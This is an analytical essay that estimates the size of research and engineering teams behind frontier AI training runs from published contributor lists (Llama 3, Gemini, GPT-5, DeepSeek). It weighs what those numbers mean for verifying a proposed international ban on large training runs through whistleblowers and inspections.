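# Size of research and engineering teams behind frontier model training runs

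## What a training run involves and which people to count

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its time, such as the latest version of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. A frontier training run is the whole process of making such a model, from the first preparation of data to release. A run uses thousands of specialised chips, often for months. It also involves researchers who decide what to try, engineers who keep the machines working, and many peripheral contributors who supply data or test the result. Reliable counts of these people are scarce. Some developers publish a list of contributors with each model, but others don't. Even when there is a long list, the team itself can be much smaller.

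The count matters for policy because several researchers have proposed international limits on AI training. A government that agreed to such limits would worry that another government was training a model in secret. It might learn of the secret project from someone working on it, and the chance of that depends partly on how many people know about the project.

### From data to release

Data engineers first collect web pages, books, computer code, images and audio, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use in training. Some also use existing models to write additional training text. Most of this work resembles ordinary large-scale data processing, and much of it requires little knowledge of the model being trained.

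Meanwhile, researchers experiment with the model's architecture (the internal structure that turns input into output) and with the procedures that adjust the model during training. They start with small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips provide. One or two researchers could do work on that scale. But many ideas that look good in a small model stop helping in a large one, so researchers have to retest the promising ones in bigger trials, which need far more chips and engineers to run them.

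Pretraining is the long first stage of training proper, which uses thousands of chips at once. The model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next word. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learnt, to improve its later predictions. Most of the research choices have been made by this point, and engineers do much of the work. They divide the model across the chips, write the low-level code that keeps every chip busy, work around hardware failures, and monitor the run at all hours for problems.

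A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is meant to fix that. The developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers, on human judgements of which answer is better, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task. Building the tasks takes a lot of work. David Luan led research and engineering at OpenAI in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was running an Amazon research lab by August 2025. That month he told the journalist Alex Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that his group was making simulated versions of office software, such as accounting programs and medical record systems, for a model to practise in. So post-training needs software developers and people who know the relevant trades, as well as specialists in reinforcement learning. It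 also needs annotators, who are paid, usually through outside companies, to write, rank or check training examples.

Evaluation staff measure what the model can do and where it might be dangerous, often using snapshots from a run still in progress. They give it standard tests, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and bring in outside specialists for subjects such as biology. For the release, engineers make the finished model fast and cheap enough to serve to customers. Product managers, security staff, lawyers and a press office also work on the release.

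The work is harder to divide than that order suggests. Luan contrasted it with writing a word processor, where one person can build the save feature and another the cloud storage with little contact. A training run produces one thing, the finished set of parameters, and one person's choice in pretraining can upset a colleague's work in reinforcement learning or slow down the final product. Luan concluded that adding people helps less here than in almost any other activity except team sports. If that is right, a core team may stay small while the list of contributors grows, and any line between the two will be somewhat arbitrary.

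### How large the runs are

The usual measure of a training run's scale is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Each operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, the highest estimate on Epoch's list.

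These figures vary in quality. Meta disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of data for Llama, so the calculation is fairly reliable. For GPT-4, Epoch bases its estimate on the hardware and the length of the run, and marks it as low-precision. Where a developer discloses too little even for that, Epoch infers the total from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases.

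The list dates from about the middle of 2025, and the biggest runs have probably grown since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok-3 appeared in early 2025, it would now use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a guess, since a developer can use new chips to serve customers or run experiments instead of for one bigger run.

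### Why a treaty would depend on insiders

The most detailed proposal for a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It contains the draft text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report it beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A further limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to additional training of models that already existed when the agreement began. The ban would have covered GPT-4, which used 21 times the 10²⁴ limit, and Grok-3, which used 460 times the limit.

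The draft relies first on chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, a run the size of Grok-3 would take roughly 900 years. Frontier training therefore requires many chips in a place with a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips or more. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

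The draft also relies on people to report violations. Article X protects anyone who does so in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials. It cancels secrecy clauses in their contracts and offers asylum to them and their families. A credible report can lead to an inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to open the site once the United States and China agree to it. In an earlier survey of the options, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start within a year, while most of the technical methods still needed years of development. In 2026, Scher ranked whistleblowers first among ways of detecting covert projects.

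The chance of keeping a forbidden run secret depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that *n* people know and that each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the run stays secret with a probability of about 61% when 50 people know, and under 1% when 500 do. Real insiders would not be independent, because a state would choose people it trusts, who would share the same fears and loyalties. The true probability would therefore fall more slowly as *n* grows than the formula implies. How often insiders report is a separate question, but a tenfold error in estimating *n* can make a nearly hopeless secret look fairly safe, or the reverse.

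Inspectors can also use normal team sizes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they check whether the number of employees a developer declares is about standard for the role, which they can do only if someone has established the standard number. A laboratory that declares 40 people for work that takes 400 elsewhere would need to explain the difference.

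### The headcounts already in circulation

Most of the existing numbers trace back to the notes on Article IX of the draft agreement, where Scher and colleagues ask how many researchers a treaty body would have to keep track of. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at "on the order of 5,000". This estimate has data under it, at least for the first half. A footnote adds up six published contributor lists:

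| Model | Developer | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Scher and colleagues used their judgement to round 2,708 up to 5,000, allowing for Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little to count, and for other companies that may have enough talent to matter. The increase of about 2,300 people equals five more lists of average length, which seems a reasonable allowance. The contents of the lists are a bigger problem. Each developer has its own rules for whom to include, and a contributor list for one model is a poor stand-in for a company's technical staff, many of whom may work on something else.

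In the same passage, Scher and colleagues also describe a common belief that a much smaller group, "likely numbering in the hundreds", is critical to frontier development. The footnote cites only the interview with Luan, quoting the phrase "sub-150".

Heath asked Luan how many people in the world could conceive and carry out the training of a frontier model as a whole. Luan said there were probably fewer than 150 whom he would trust with a giant amount of computing power for that purpose. He added another 500 or so who would be extremely valuable contributors alongside them, and agreed that the total was probably below 1,000. "Hundreds" is therefore a fair summary, but it is one man's impression. In the same interview, he argued that tiny teams with lots of computing power are the correct recipe for a frontier lab, and he described his own lab that way. He was also counting experienced leaders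 across the whole industry, so his figures are not staff numbers for any single run, and he stressed that junior people make a massive difference very quickly.

The widest estimate, from the draft agreement, is that "thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Scher repeats it in 2026, citing the draft, and adds that tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure, but offers no new evidence. The draft's estimate is not based on a separate count. It seems to be inferred from the figures in the Article IX notes: the 5,000 technical staff, about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences (a figure without a footnote), around a million employees of chip and hardware companies, and the millions with some basic technical knowledge of AI.

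Scher and Thiergart's phrase "hundreds to thousands of experts" refers to specialists in content moderation systems, which filter a finished model's inputs and outputs, so it is not a fourth estimate.

All of this comes from one small research group, with Scher as an author each time. Of the three genuine estimates, only the figure of 5,000 is based on published records, which account for a little over half of it.

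### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The estimates above don't answer the question a treaty inspector would ask about a particular secret project. Distinguishing four quantities helps answer it.

The easiest count to find is the number of names on a contributor list, such as the 470 for GPT-5. The list includes everyone the developer chose to credit, whether they worked on the model for two years or two weeks.

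The concurrent team is the average number of people who work on the model at one time. If 400 people each work on a project for half its length, the list has 400 names and the concurrent team is 200. The concurrent team is a better guide than the list to how many desks and salaries a run needs, and to how many people an inspector should expect to find on a given day.

Another group consists of people whose work shows them roughly how much computing the run uses in total. An engineer who divides the model across the chips will almost certainly know this, but someone who removes duplicate web pages may never learn it. A finance manager who pays for the chips or a contractor who arranges the electricity may also know the scale well without appearing on any contributor list, so this group is not just a subset of the listed contributors.

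The people who know the purpose are those who know the run's scale, what the model is for and, under a treaty, that the run is forbidden. Knowing the scale is not enough to know that a run is forbidden, because under the draft agreement a technical body may authorise exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. An engineer might therefore know that a run has passed the limit and still believe, because a manager said so, that it has permission. Baker and colleagues consider this problem from the inspectors' side, and list among the challenges ensuring that whistleblowers have enough information to report signs of a violation. They propose letting employees check, in an interview, what the developer has officially declared. The engineer could then find out whether anyone had declared the run.

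## Reading a contributor list

Developers publish names, while an inspector wants to know how many people are at work on a run. Getting from the names to that number takes five steps:

1. Find the developer's rule for who gets onto the list.
2. Remove people outside research and engineering, such as annotators, lawyers and brand managers. Those who remain are the technical names.
3. Merge entries that refer to the same person.
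4. Check whether the list covers one model, several models, or only part of a run.
5. Multiply the number of names in each group by the share of the project that its members worked on. The sum is the concurrent team.

None of the lists discussed below contains enough information for all five. Meta states how long its people worked on Llama 3 but not what they did, and DeepSeek describes its people's work without giving durations.

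### What earns a place

Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) lists people as core contributors if they worked on the model for at least two thirds of the project, and as contributors if they worked on it for at least one fifth. Meta thanks more than a hundred others by name in the acknowledgements. This rule is the most useful of those described here because readers can use it in calculations. But Meta does not say when the project began, who tracked the time, or whether someone who worked on Llama one day a week throughout would count as a contributor.

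For Gemini 1.0 (2023), Google sorted people by role. The definitions are easy to miss because they come near the end of the report, after many pages of names. A lead was responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, a core contributor had "significant impact throughout the project", and a contributor was partially involved. There were also overall technical leads, and program leads who handled the organisation. Core contributors were defined by their impact and not their hours, so a senior person might qualify by working a few hours a week throughout the project. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin is listed as a core contributor, but the list doesn't show how much time he spent.

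By 2025 Google had dropped these distinctions for its main models. The Gemini 2.5 report lists everyone under one heading, contributors, in random order, and describes an effort of over 3,000 people, including operations staff. But Google still lists core contributors separately for Gemma, its family of open models, as in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026).

DeepSeek's contributor list for V3 has three headings: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. It sets no minimum time or effort for being listed. Many smaller developers copy the two tiers that Meta and Google used but don't explain what they mean. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), about a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, separates core contributors from contributors but defines neither group.

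Symbols also need checking, because their meanings vary between papers. DeepSeek puts a star beside people who have left, and Cheon and colleagues put one beside people whose affiliation has changed since the work. *Orca* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model tested on real robots, puts stars beside the first five people named, wherever their names appear. A reader who applied DeepSeek's meaning to *Orca* would conclude that all five had left.

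### Removing non-technical names and repeats

DeepSeek's headings make the second step easy. Removing the names under annotation and business cuts the V3 list from 199 entries to 150. Other lists need more judgement. Wang and colleagues credit 52 different people for Orca. Six of them worked in product and operations or in brand management and clearly should be removed. Four more were in "platform management" or "system management", which could mean running the computing cluster or doing administration. Another nine are expert consultants, who may have shaped the model or had little involvement. Orca therefore has between 33 and 46 technical names, depending on how many of these thirteen people are counted.

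The same problem is much bigger in the Gemini 1.0 report, because Google credits the staff of its consumer app along with those who trained the model. The report names 34 leads for the model and 44 for the app. Some of the app leads managed the product, but others led fine-tuning or evaluation, which are part of a training run, so a reader can't simply exclude everyone listed under the app. Google gives no specialities for anyone below the leads, so a reader can't tell which of the hundreds of core contributors worked mainly on the app. Meta's list for Llama 3 gives no roles even for its leaders, so the second step is impossible.

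Names repeat mostly in lists that developers sort by task. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of open-source language models and credits people separately for the data used in pretraining, in post-training, and in a stage between the two. These three headings have 11, 30 and 17 entries, 58 in total, but only 35 different people, so adding them up would overstate the size of the data team by about two thirds.

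The effect is usually smaller than that. On OpenAI's list for o1, a model it released in 2024, about 20 of some 255 entries repeat a person listed elsewhere, and one research leader appears under three headings. A search for exact matches would miss some of these repeats, because one surname has a hyphen under one heading and none under another, and a safety researcher listed as Toyer in one place is probably the Toizer listed in another. DeepSeek's 199 entries include two names that appear under both a technical and a non-technical heading. It seems sensible to count anyone listed under at least one technical heading, which leaves DeepSeek's 150 unchanged. Meta's list of contributors prints two names twice in a row, presumably by mistake.

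Merging repeated names can also combine different people. One common Chinese name appears three times in the Gemini 1.0 list, and at a company as large as Google these could easily be three people. DeepSeek lists some staff only by initials and surname, which makes them hard to check against other records. In lists of several hundred names, such errors probably change the total by a few per cent, so they matter less than the choice of which categories to remove.

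### One model, several models, or part of a run

The Llama 3 report covers three text models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and experiments in which Meta's researchers added image, video and speech abilities that were not yet ready for release. The speech work used a separate encoder, its own training stages and 230,000 hours of transcribed recordings. A developer that wanted only the largest text model would not have needed the speech team, but Meta credits everyone on one list.

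When a contributor list covers a family of models, the number of names is an upper limit on the team for any one of them. If the list is sorted by task, the estimate can be improved by removing the teams that worked on abilities the model doesn't need. Dividing the names by the number of models would give too low a figure, because models in a family share most of their data preparation, software and machines, and the smaller ones add little work once the large one is under way.

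Some contributor lists cover only part of a training run. OpenAI's list for o1 credits people for reasoning research and safety but has no heading for pretraining or data collection. Models like o1 learn to reason in post-training, after the underlying model has been pretrained. The list therefore probably omits people who worked only on pretraining, and so undercounts everyone needed to produce o1 from scratch.

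Adding up a developer's lists for different models doesn't solve this, because the same staff move from one model to the next. At least a dozen of the core contributors El Abd and colleagues name for Gemma 4 also appear on the Gemini 2.5 list from about a year earlier.

### From names to a concurrent team

Llama 3 is the only case where a stated rule allows a calculation. *AI Hyperauthorship*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, counted 222 core contributors and 311 other contributors on Meta's list, 533 people in all. Scher and colleagues put the total at 559. The 5% difference may come from different versions of the report, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about contributors' time.

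Under Meta's rule, a core contributor worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration. A contributor worked on it for between one fifth and two thirds, because anyone who stayed longer would have counted as core.

| Group | Names | Share of project | Concurrent, low | Concurrent, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core contributors | 222 | 2/3 to 1 | 148 | 222 |
| Contributors | 311 | 1/5 to 2/3 | 62 | 207 |
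| Total | 533 | | 210 | 429 |

Meta therefore had about 210 to 430 people working on Llama 3 on average at any one time, or 39% to 81% of the names. Both ends are unlikely; the low end, for example, requires everyone to have left as soon as they qualified for their group. If the stays were spread evenly between the limits, the average core contributor worked for five sixths of the project and the average contributor for 43% of it, which gives a concurrent team of about 320, or 60% of the names. That is a reasonable single guess, although Meta has published nothing that confirms the even spread.

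The calculation assumes that people worked on Llama full time while they were on the project. This probably overstates the time some of them spent on it, since engineers at a company like Meta often work on several projects at once. If the core group worked full time and the contributors half time, the range falls to between 180 and 325. If everyone worked half time, it falls to between 105 and 215, but that is hard to believe of the core group.

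The team was also probably larger than the average during the middle third of the project. Anyone who stayed for two thirds of the project without a break must have been there for all of that period, because they could have joined no later than one third of the way through and left no earlier than two thirds of the way through. So all 222 core contributors were on the project together during that time, along with some of the 311.

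Leaving out people who spent less than a fifth of the project on Llama hardly affects the estimate of the concurrent team's size. A hundred people who each spent a tenth of the project on it would add only ten to that team. They would matter much more to secrecy, since each of them might have learned what the project was.

The other rules permit only rougher versions of this calculation. For Gemini 1.0, one could assume that leads and core contributors were present throughout and count anywhere from almost none to almost all of the contributors. The concurrent team would then be somewhere between the number of core names and the length of the whole list, which still includes the app's staff. DeepSeek's categories are not based on time, so its count of technical names is only an upper limit. Llama's range of 40% to 80% may not fit other developers. A small company with one main model would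 probably be near the top of that range, because its staff have less other work. A developer that credits people for a week's help would be below it.

### Honorary names and missing people

People who study scientific publishing distinguish honorary authors, who are named on a paper but contributed little to it, from ghost authors, who contributed but are not named. Contributor lists contain errors of both kinds. Surveys of these practices mostly cover medical journals, and their rates would be a poor guide to company lists, which follow different rules.

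Honorary names are easy to add to a list of several hundred, since one more doesn't visibly reduce anyone else's credit. A minimum time requirement like Meta's partly guards against this, while a test of "significant impact" leaves the decision to whoever compiles the list. Developers also differ in how they credit executives. Meta thanks Mark Zuckerberg in the acknowledgements but leaves him off the contributor list. OpenAI's o1 list includes eight people under executive leadership, among them its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some of the eight directed the research and others ran the company, so a careful count would consider each person separately.

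Generous crediting rules can make author lists very long, as they do in physics. Language Log cites a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson that had 5,154 authors, about ten times as many as Llama 3. The paper combined results from ATLAS and CMS, two large detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Each detector's collaboration credits its whole qualified membership on its main papers, including people who built or maintained the detector but took no part in the analysis. The figure of 5,154 therefore reflects the size of two long-lived organisations, not the number of people needed to measure one particle's mass. Gemini 2.5's figure of over 3,000 looks similar. It may be a fair measure of how many people at Google had some part in Gemini, but it is a bad measure of how many are needed to train such a model.

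The number of people missing from a contributor list is harder to estimate, because the evidence for them is usually a sentence of thanks. At the end of the Gemini 1.0 report, Google thanks twelve teams without naming their members. They include the team behind Borg, the software that assigns work to machines across Google's data centres, and the teams that maintain the company's AI supercomputers. Others write the programs that translate a model's code into instructions for the chips. A training run of that size needs these teams, but they serve all of Google, so only part of their time goes to Gemini.

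OpenAI relied on Microsoft for much of the same work. It thanks Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, for designing and managing the infrastructure on which it trained o1, but doesn't name the people involved. It also thanks its own recruiting, finance, legal and operations staff as groups, though a count of technical staff would exclude them anyway.

Nearly every contributor list omits contractors. To test Gemini's consumer app, Google recruited 50 "power users" through an outside vendor and hired security testers through a partner agency. Independent groups tested the largest Gemini model over several weeks, without access to its parameters or pretraining data. Testers like these know that a model exists and roughly what it can do, but they learn little from their work about how much computing went into it. The same is generally true of annotators. DeepSeek is unusual in listing 31 annotators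 by name.

Contributor lists from large companies probably overstate the concurrent technical team on balance, because courtesy credit, product staff and side projects add many names, and shared teams contribute only a fraction of their time. The lists could well understate the number of people who know the scale of a run, since they seldom include the engineers who allocate the machines or the suppliers who provide them.

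### Developers that publish no list

Anthropic and xAI are the main gaps, and Scher and colleagues had to make an allowance for them. Developers have good reason to withhold names, since rivals can use a contributor list to find people to recruit.

Some projects still publish detailed lists, including A.X K1, Orca, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon in 2026. But these projects are smaller or more open than the leading companies' flagship models, and by 2025 Google had stopped giving roles in the list for its own flagship. The models whose staffing a treaty body would most want to know are therefore less well documented. For a company without a list, analysts have to work down from its total staff, or use a competitor's figure and assume that the two companies organise their work similarly.

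## Comparing the published lists: Gemini, Llama, GPT and DeepSeek

Google credits 3,295 people for Gemini 2.5, while the Chinese company Moonshot credits 168 for Kimi K2, released the same year. The table compares these and the other main lists, and gives each developer's rule for inclusion and the training FLOP where a usable figure exists.

| Model | Year | Names | Technical names | Who is on the list | Training FLOP |
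|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | 78 leads and hundreds of others | – | People in roles defined by impact, including app staff | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | 1,135 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 533 | – | Anyone who spent a fifth of the project on it | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| o1 | 2024 | about 235 | – | Reasoning and safety staff, executives; no pretraining heading | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 197 | 150 | Staff by department, no minimum time | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
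| Qwen3 | 2025 | 177 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 168 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 470 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 3,295 | – | Everyone involved, including operations staff; no roles | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 262 | 211 | Staff by department, no minimum time | about 4 × 10²⁴, mostly from V3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 318 | 270 | Staff by department, no minimum time | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (larger model) |

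Scher and colleagues counted the names for Gemini 1.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GPT-5, and Language Log counted those for Llama 3. The DeepSeek figures are direct counts from the company's three reports. The Gemini 2.5 figure of 3,295 comes from Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, a July 2025 post quoting the news site Ars Technica. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives only a round number, over 3,000. The 3,295 count is slightly too high because at least three people seem to appear twice, for example once under a full first name and once under its short form.

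A name near the top of the Gemini list is no sign of a larger contribution. Google describes the order as random, but the machine-learning researcher David Ha noticed that the initials of the first 43 people spell out a sentence about Gemini models thinking and replying in a flash, so somebody arranged at least those names.

The lists from 2023 and 2024 are out of date and useful mainly for seeing how one developer's list changes over time. Even the newest list in the table is for a model, V4, that DeepSeek (2026) estimates was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning when it came out.

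### DeepSeek's three lists

DeepSeek is the only developer in the table that separates technical staff from everyone else in the same way each time, so its lists are the best evidence of how a team grows. This is how the entries divide:

| Category | V3 (2024) | V3.2 (2025) | V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 150 | 211 | 270 |
| Data annotation | 31 | 27 | no such category |
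| Business and compliance | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| All entries | 199 | 262 | 318 |

The list from DeepSeek (2024) has 199 entries but 197 people, because two people each appear under two headings. The V4 list has one name twice in a row under research and engineering. The two earlier lists have that name only once, so the repeat could be a misprint or a new colleague with the same name. The technical count for V4 is therefore 269 or 270.

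The totals understate the growth of the technical team because V3's total includes annotators and V4's does not. From V3 to V4, the total rises by 60%, while the number of technical names rises by 80%. Excluding annotators from V3 as well gives a rise of about 90%, but part of that comes from business and compliance staff, who increased from 18 to 48. Technical names are therefore the only sound basis for comparing the three lists.

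It isn't clear what happened to DeepSeek's annotators. DeepSeek (2025) names 27, all of whom were annotators on the V3 list a year earlier. Of the other four annotators on the V3 list, three had moved to business and compliance, and the fourth, who had also been listed under research and engineering, was now listed only there. None of the 27 appears on the V4 list, except possibly one who was previously listed only by initials and surname and could be one of V4's business staff. It seems unlikely that the whole group left within months when none of the annotators had left in the previous year. DeepSeek may have stopped crediting annotators or moved the work to people outside the company, so the missing category doesn't show that V4 needed no annotation.

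The boundary of the technical category is also slightly unclear. DeepSeek listed one person as technical for V3 but under business and compliance for V3.2, and listed another under both headings for V3 but only under business and compliance for V3.2. Two people out of 150 hardly affect the comparison.

These lists may name the people who worked on each model, or simply the company's technical staff. About 200 of the 211 technical names for V3.2 appear again under V4, as do about 130 of the 150 for V3, assuming that "H. Zhang" on an early list is the "Han Zhang" on a later one, and likewise for three other names. This much overlap would be expected if DeepSeek credits nearly every researcher and engineer it employs, but also if nearly all of them work on each main model, so the lists alone can't settle the question.

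### Why Gemini 2.5 has 3,295 names

Gemini 2.5 lists about ten times as many names as DeepSeek-V4 and more than twelve times as many as V3.2, which came out the same year as Gemini 2.5. At least five things could contribute to the gap: how freely Google gives credit, how many products use the model, how many models the report covers, Google's own chips, and a real difference in how many people the work required. Google doesn't list roles, so nobody can divide the 3,295 names exactly among these causes, but there is some evidence on each.

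Google's own earlier list is the best test of how much credit policy affects the length of a list, because the company and its chips stay the same. The list for Gemini 1.5 had 1,135 names, and the one for Gemini 2.5, about a year later, had almost three times as many. The project grew in that time, but a looser rule for inclusion seems a likelier explanation for much of the increase than a near tripling of the people doing substantial work on Gemini. The 2.5 list includes operations staff as well as Sergey Brin, Demis Hassabis (who runs Google's AI laboratory) and Jeff Dean (its chief scientist). One commenter on Slashdot guessed that a department may find it easier to print every name than to work out who really prepared the training data, which would fit a list with no roles.

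However, DeepSeek also gives credit fairly freely, as about 15% of the people on the V4 list are business and compliance staff. If both companies are generous, the length of each list depends mainly on how many employees had anything to do with the model, and at Google that could be thousands. Google's credit policy therefore makes a large difference only because it has so many people to credit.

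Each product built on Gemini needs engineers to adapt and test the model, and they may well count as contributors. When Google published the 2.5 report, its models powered AI Overviews, the summaries above search results (over 1.5 billion monthly users), and the Gemini app (400 million). Gemini also answers spoken questions aloud and powers a research assistant that searches the web over many steps.

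The Gemini 1.0 list, which named 34 leads for the model and 44 for the app, allows a rough estimate of this share. If the whole 2.5 list had the same mix, about 1,440 of the 3,295 people would have worked mainly on the model, which suggests that products could account for more than half of the list. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because leads may not be typical of the people below them, some of the app's leads did work that belongs to a training run, and the mix may have changed since 2023.

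Gemini 2.5 also handles more types of input and output than DeepSeek's models. It takes in text, images, audio and up to three hours of video, and can produce speech. Its audio training data covers more than 200 languages. DeepSeek describes V3 and V4 as language models, and its reports on them include no comparable work on speech or video. Training a text model wouldn't require Google's audio and video specialists or Meta's speech team, but Google's list doesn't show how many of these specialists it includes.

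**Number of models.** The 2.5 report covers four models: 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Even if each had a separate team of equal size, there would be about 820 names per model, still more than twice the 318 that V4 lists for two models. And the teams certainly overlapped, because Google trains its smaller models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the predictions of a large one.

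However, the report covers two generations. The training data ends in June 2024 for the 2.0 models and in January 2025 for the 2.5 models, so Google must have prepared data at least twice. The list would include people who worked on only one generation, which probably adds some names but can't explain a tenfold gap.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs, which it designs itself, in several groups of 8,960 across multiple data centres. Google therefore employs people to design the chips and write the software that runs on them, work that Nvidia's staff do for most other developers.

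Many of these people may be on the 2.5 list. Unlike the Gemini 1.0 report, the 2.5 report has no separate thanks to infrastructure teams, and it includes infrastructure among the areas the listed contributors worked on. Google may therefore have moved some of those teams from the thanks to the list. But the Gemini 1.5 report lists only 1,135 people, even though those models also ran on Google's chips, so having its own chips does not by itself require Google to list thousands.

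DeepSeek's engineers also do a lot of low-level work, even though they buy their chips. For V3 they wrote their own code for communication between machines and a scheduling method that lets the chips compute while they exchange data. They also developed a way to speed up much of the arithmetic by using less precise numbers. The people who did this are presumably among the 150. So the difference is mostly in designing chips and maintaining shared systems, and an inspector would not expect to find either kind of work in a project that had bought its hardware.

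After these allowances, Google still probably has more people working on its models than DeepSeek does. Meta's rule gives a range of about 40% to 80% for Llama 3. Applying that range to the 1,440 people who may have worked mainly on Google's models gives a team of about 550 to 1,150 people working at the same time. DeepSeek's team would be at most 270 for V4, and about 220 at the top of Meta's range. On these figures, Google's team is two to five times as large.

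That guess has two weak steps, the split between model and product and the use of Meta's range for Google. I expect the true ratio to be nearer the lower end for a text model alone, since the 1,440 would include people who worked on sound and video. Most of the tenfold gap probably comes from what Google does with Gemini and whom it chooses to thank, and a smaller part from how many people it puts on training.

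OpenAI also serves a very large public and builds products around its models, yet its GPT-5 list has 470 names, one seventh as many as Google's. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may list people more strictly and has relied on Microsoft for much of its computing infrastructure. But it shows that a leading company with a popular product can publish a list of a few hundred names.

### Do names rise with training FLOP?

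If bigger runs needed proportionally more people, an inspector could estimate the size of a hidden team from the number of chips it used. The DeepSeek and Llama lists allow a limited test of whether team size grows this way.

DeepSeek publishes enough to estimate its training FLOP. The usual rule is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or a piece of one). In DeepSeek's models, only a fraction of the parameters are active for any given token. For V3, DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the larger V4 model, it reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller V4 model adds another 2.5 × 10²⁴. These figures exclude post-training and all earlier experiments.

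| Comparison | Ratio of FLOP | Ratio of names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to the larger V4 model | 3.0 | 1.8 (technical names) |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3's largest model | 11.6 | 2.7 (all names) |

In both cases, the number of names grows much more slowly than the number of FLOP, very roughly as its square root. These cases don't establish a law. DeepSeek had over a year to hire between V3 and V4, and might have grown just as much even if V4 had been no bigger. Meta differs from DeepSeek in size and in whom it credits, and its list also covers speech and video experiments that the FLOP figure leaves out.

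V3.2 is the clearest sign that something other than compute drives the number of names listed. DeepSeek built it by continuing to train a descendant of V3 on about 950 billion more tokens, which took some 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Post-training used more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining, or at least another 3 × 10²³ FLOP if the comparison is with V3's pretraining. The total is about a sixth of the compute used for V3, yet V3.2 has 211 technical names, 41% more than V3.

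The variety of the work did grow. Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours, about 0.2%. For V3.2, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 difficult prompts for training. It also trained separate specialist models for writing, general questions and six other areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to produce training data for the final model. For V4, DeepSeek similarly trains specialists independently, then merges them into one model.

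This work may also be easier to divide among people than the kind of training Luan described. A group can improve the mathematics specialist for weeks without disturbing the group that works on web search. If so, the number of people who can usefully work on a model depends partly on how many such areas the developer wants to cover. DeepSeek's technical list grew as its post-training did, which is consistent with this explanation, but the lists for V3.2 and V4 don't show who worked on what. DeepSeek may also have hired people for V4 and credited them on V3.2 because they were already there.

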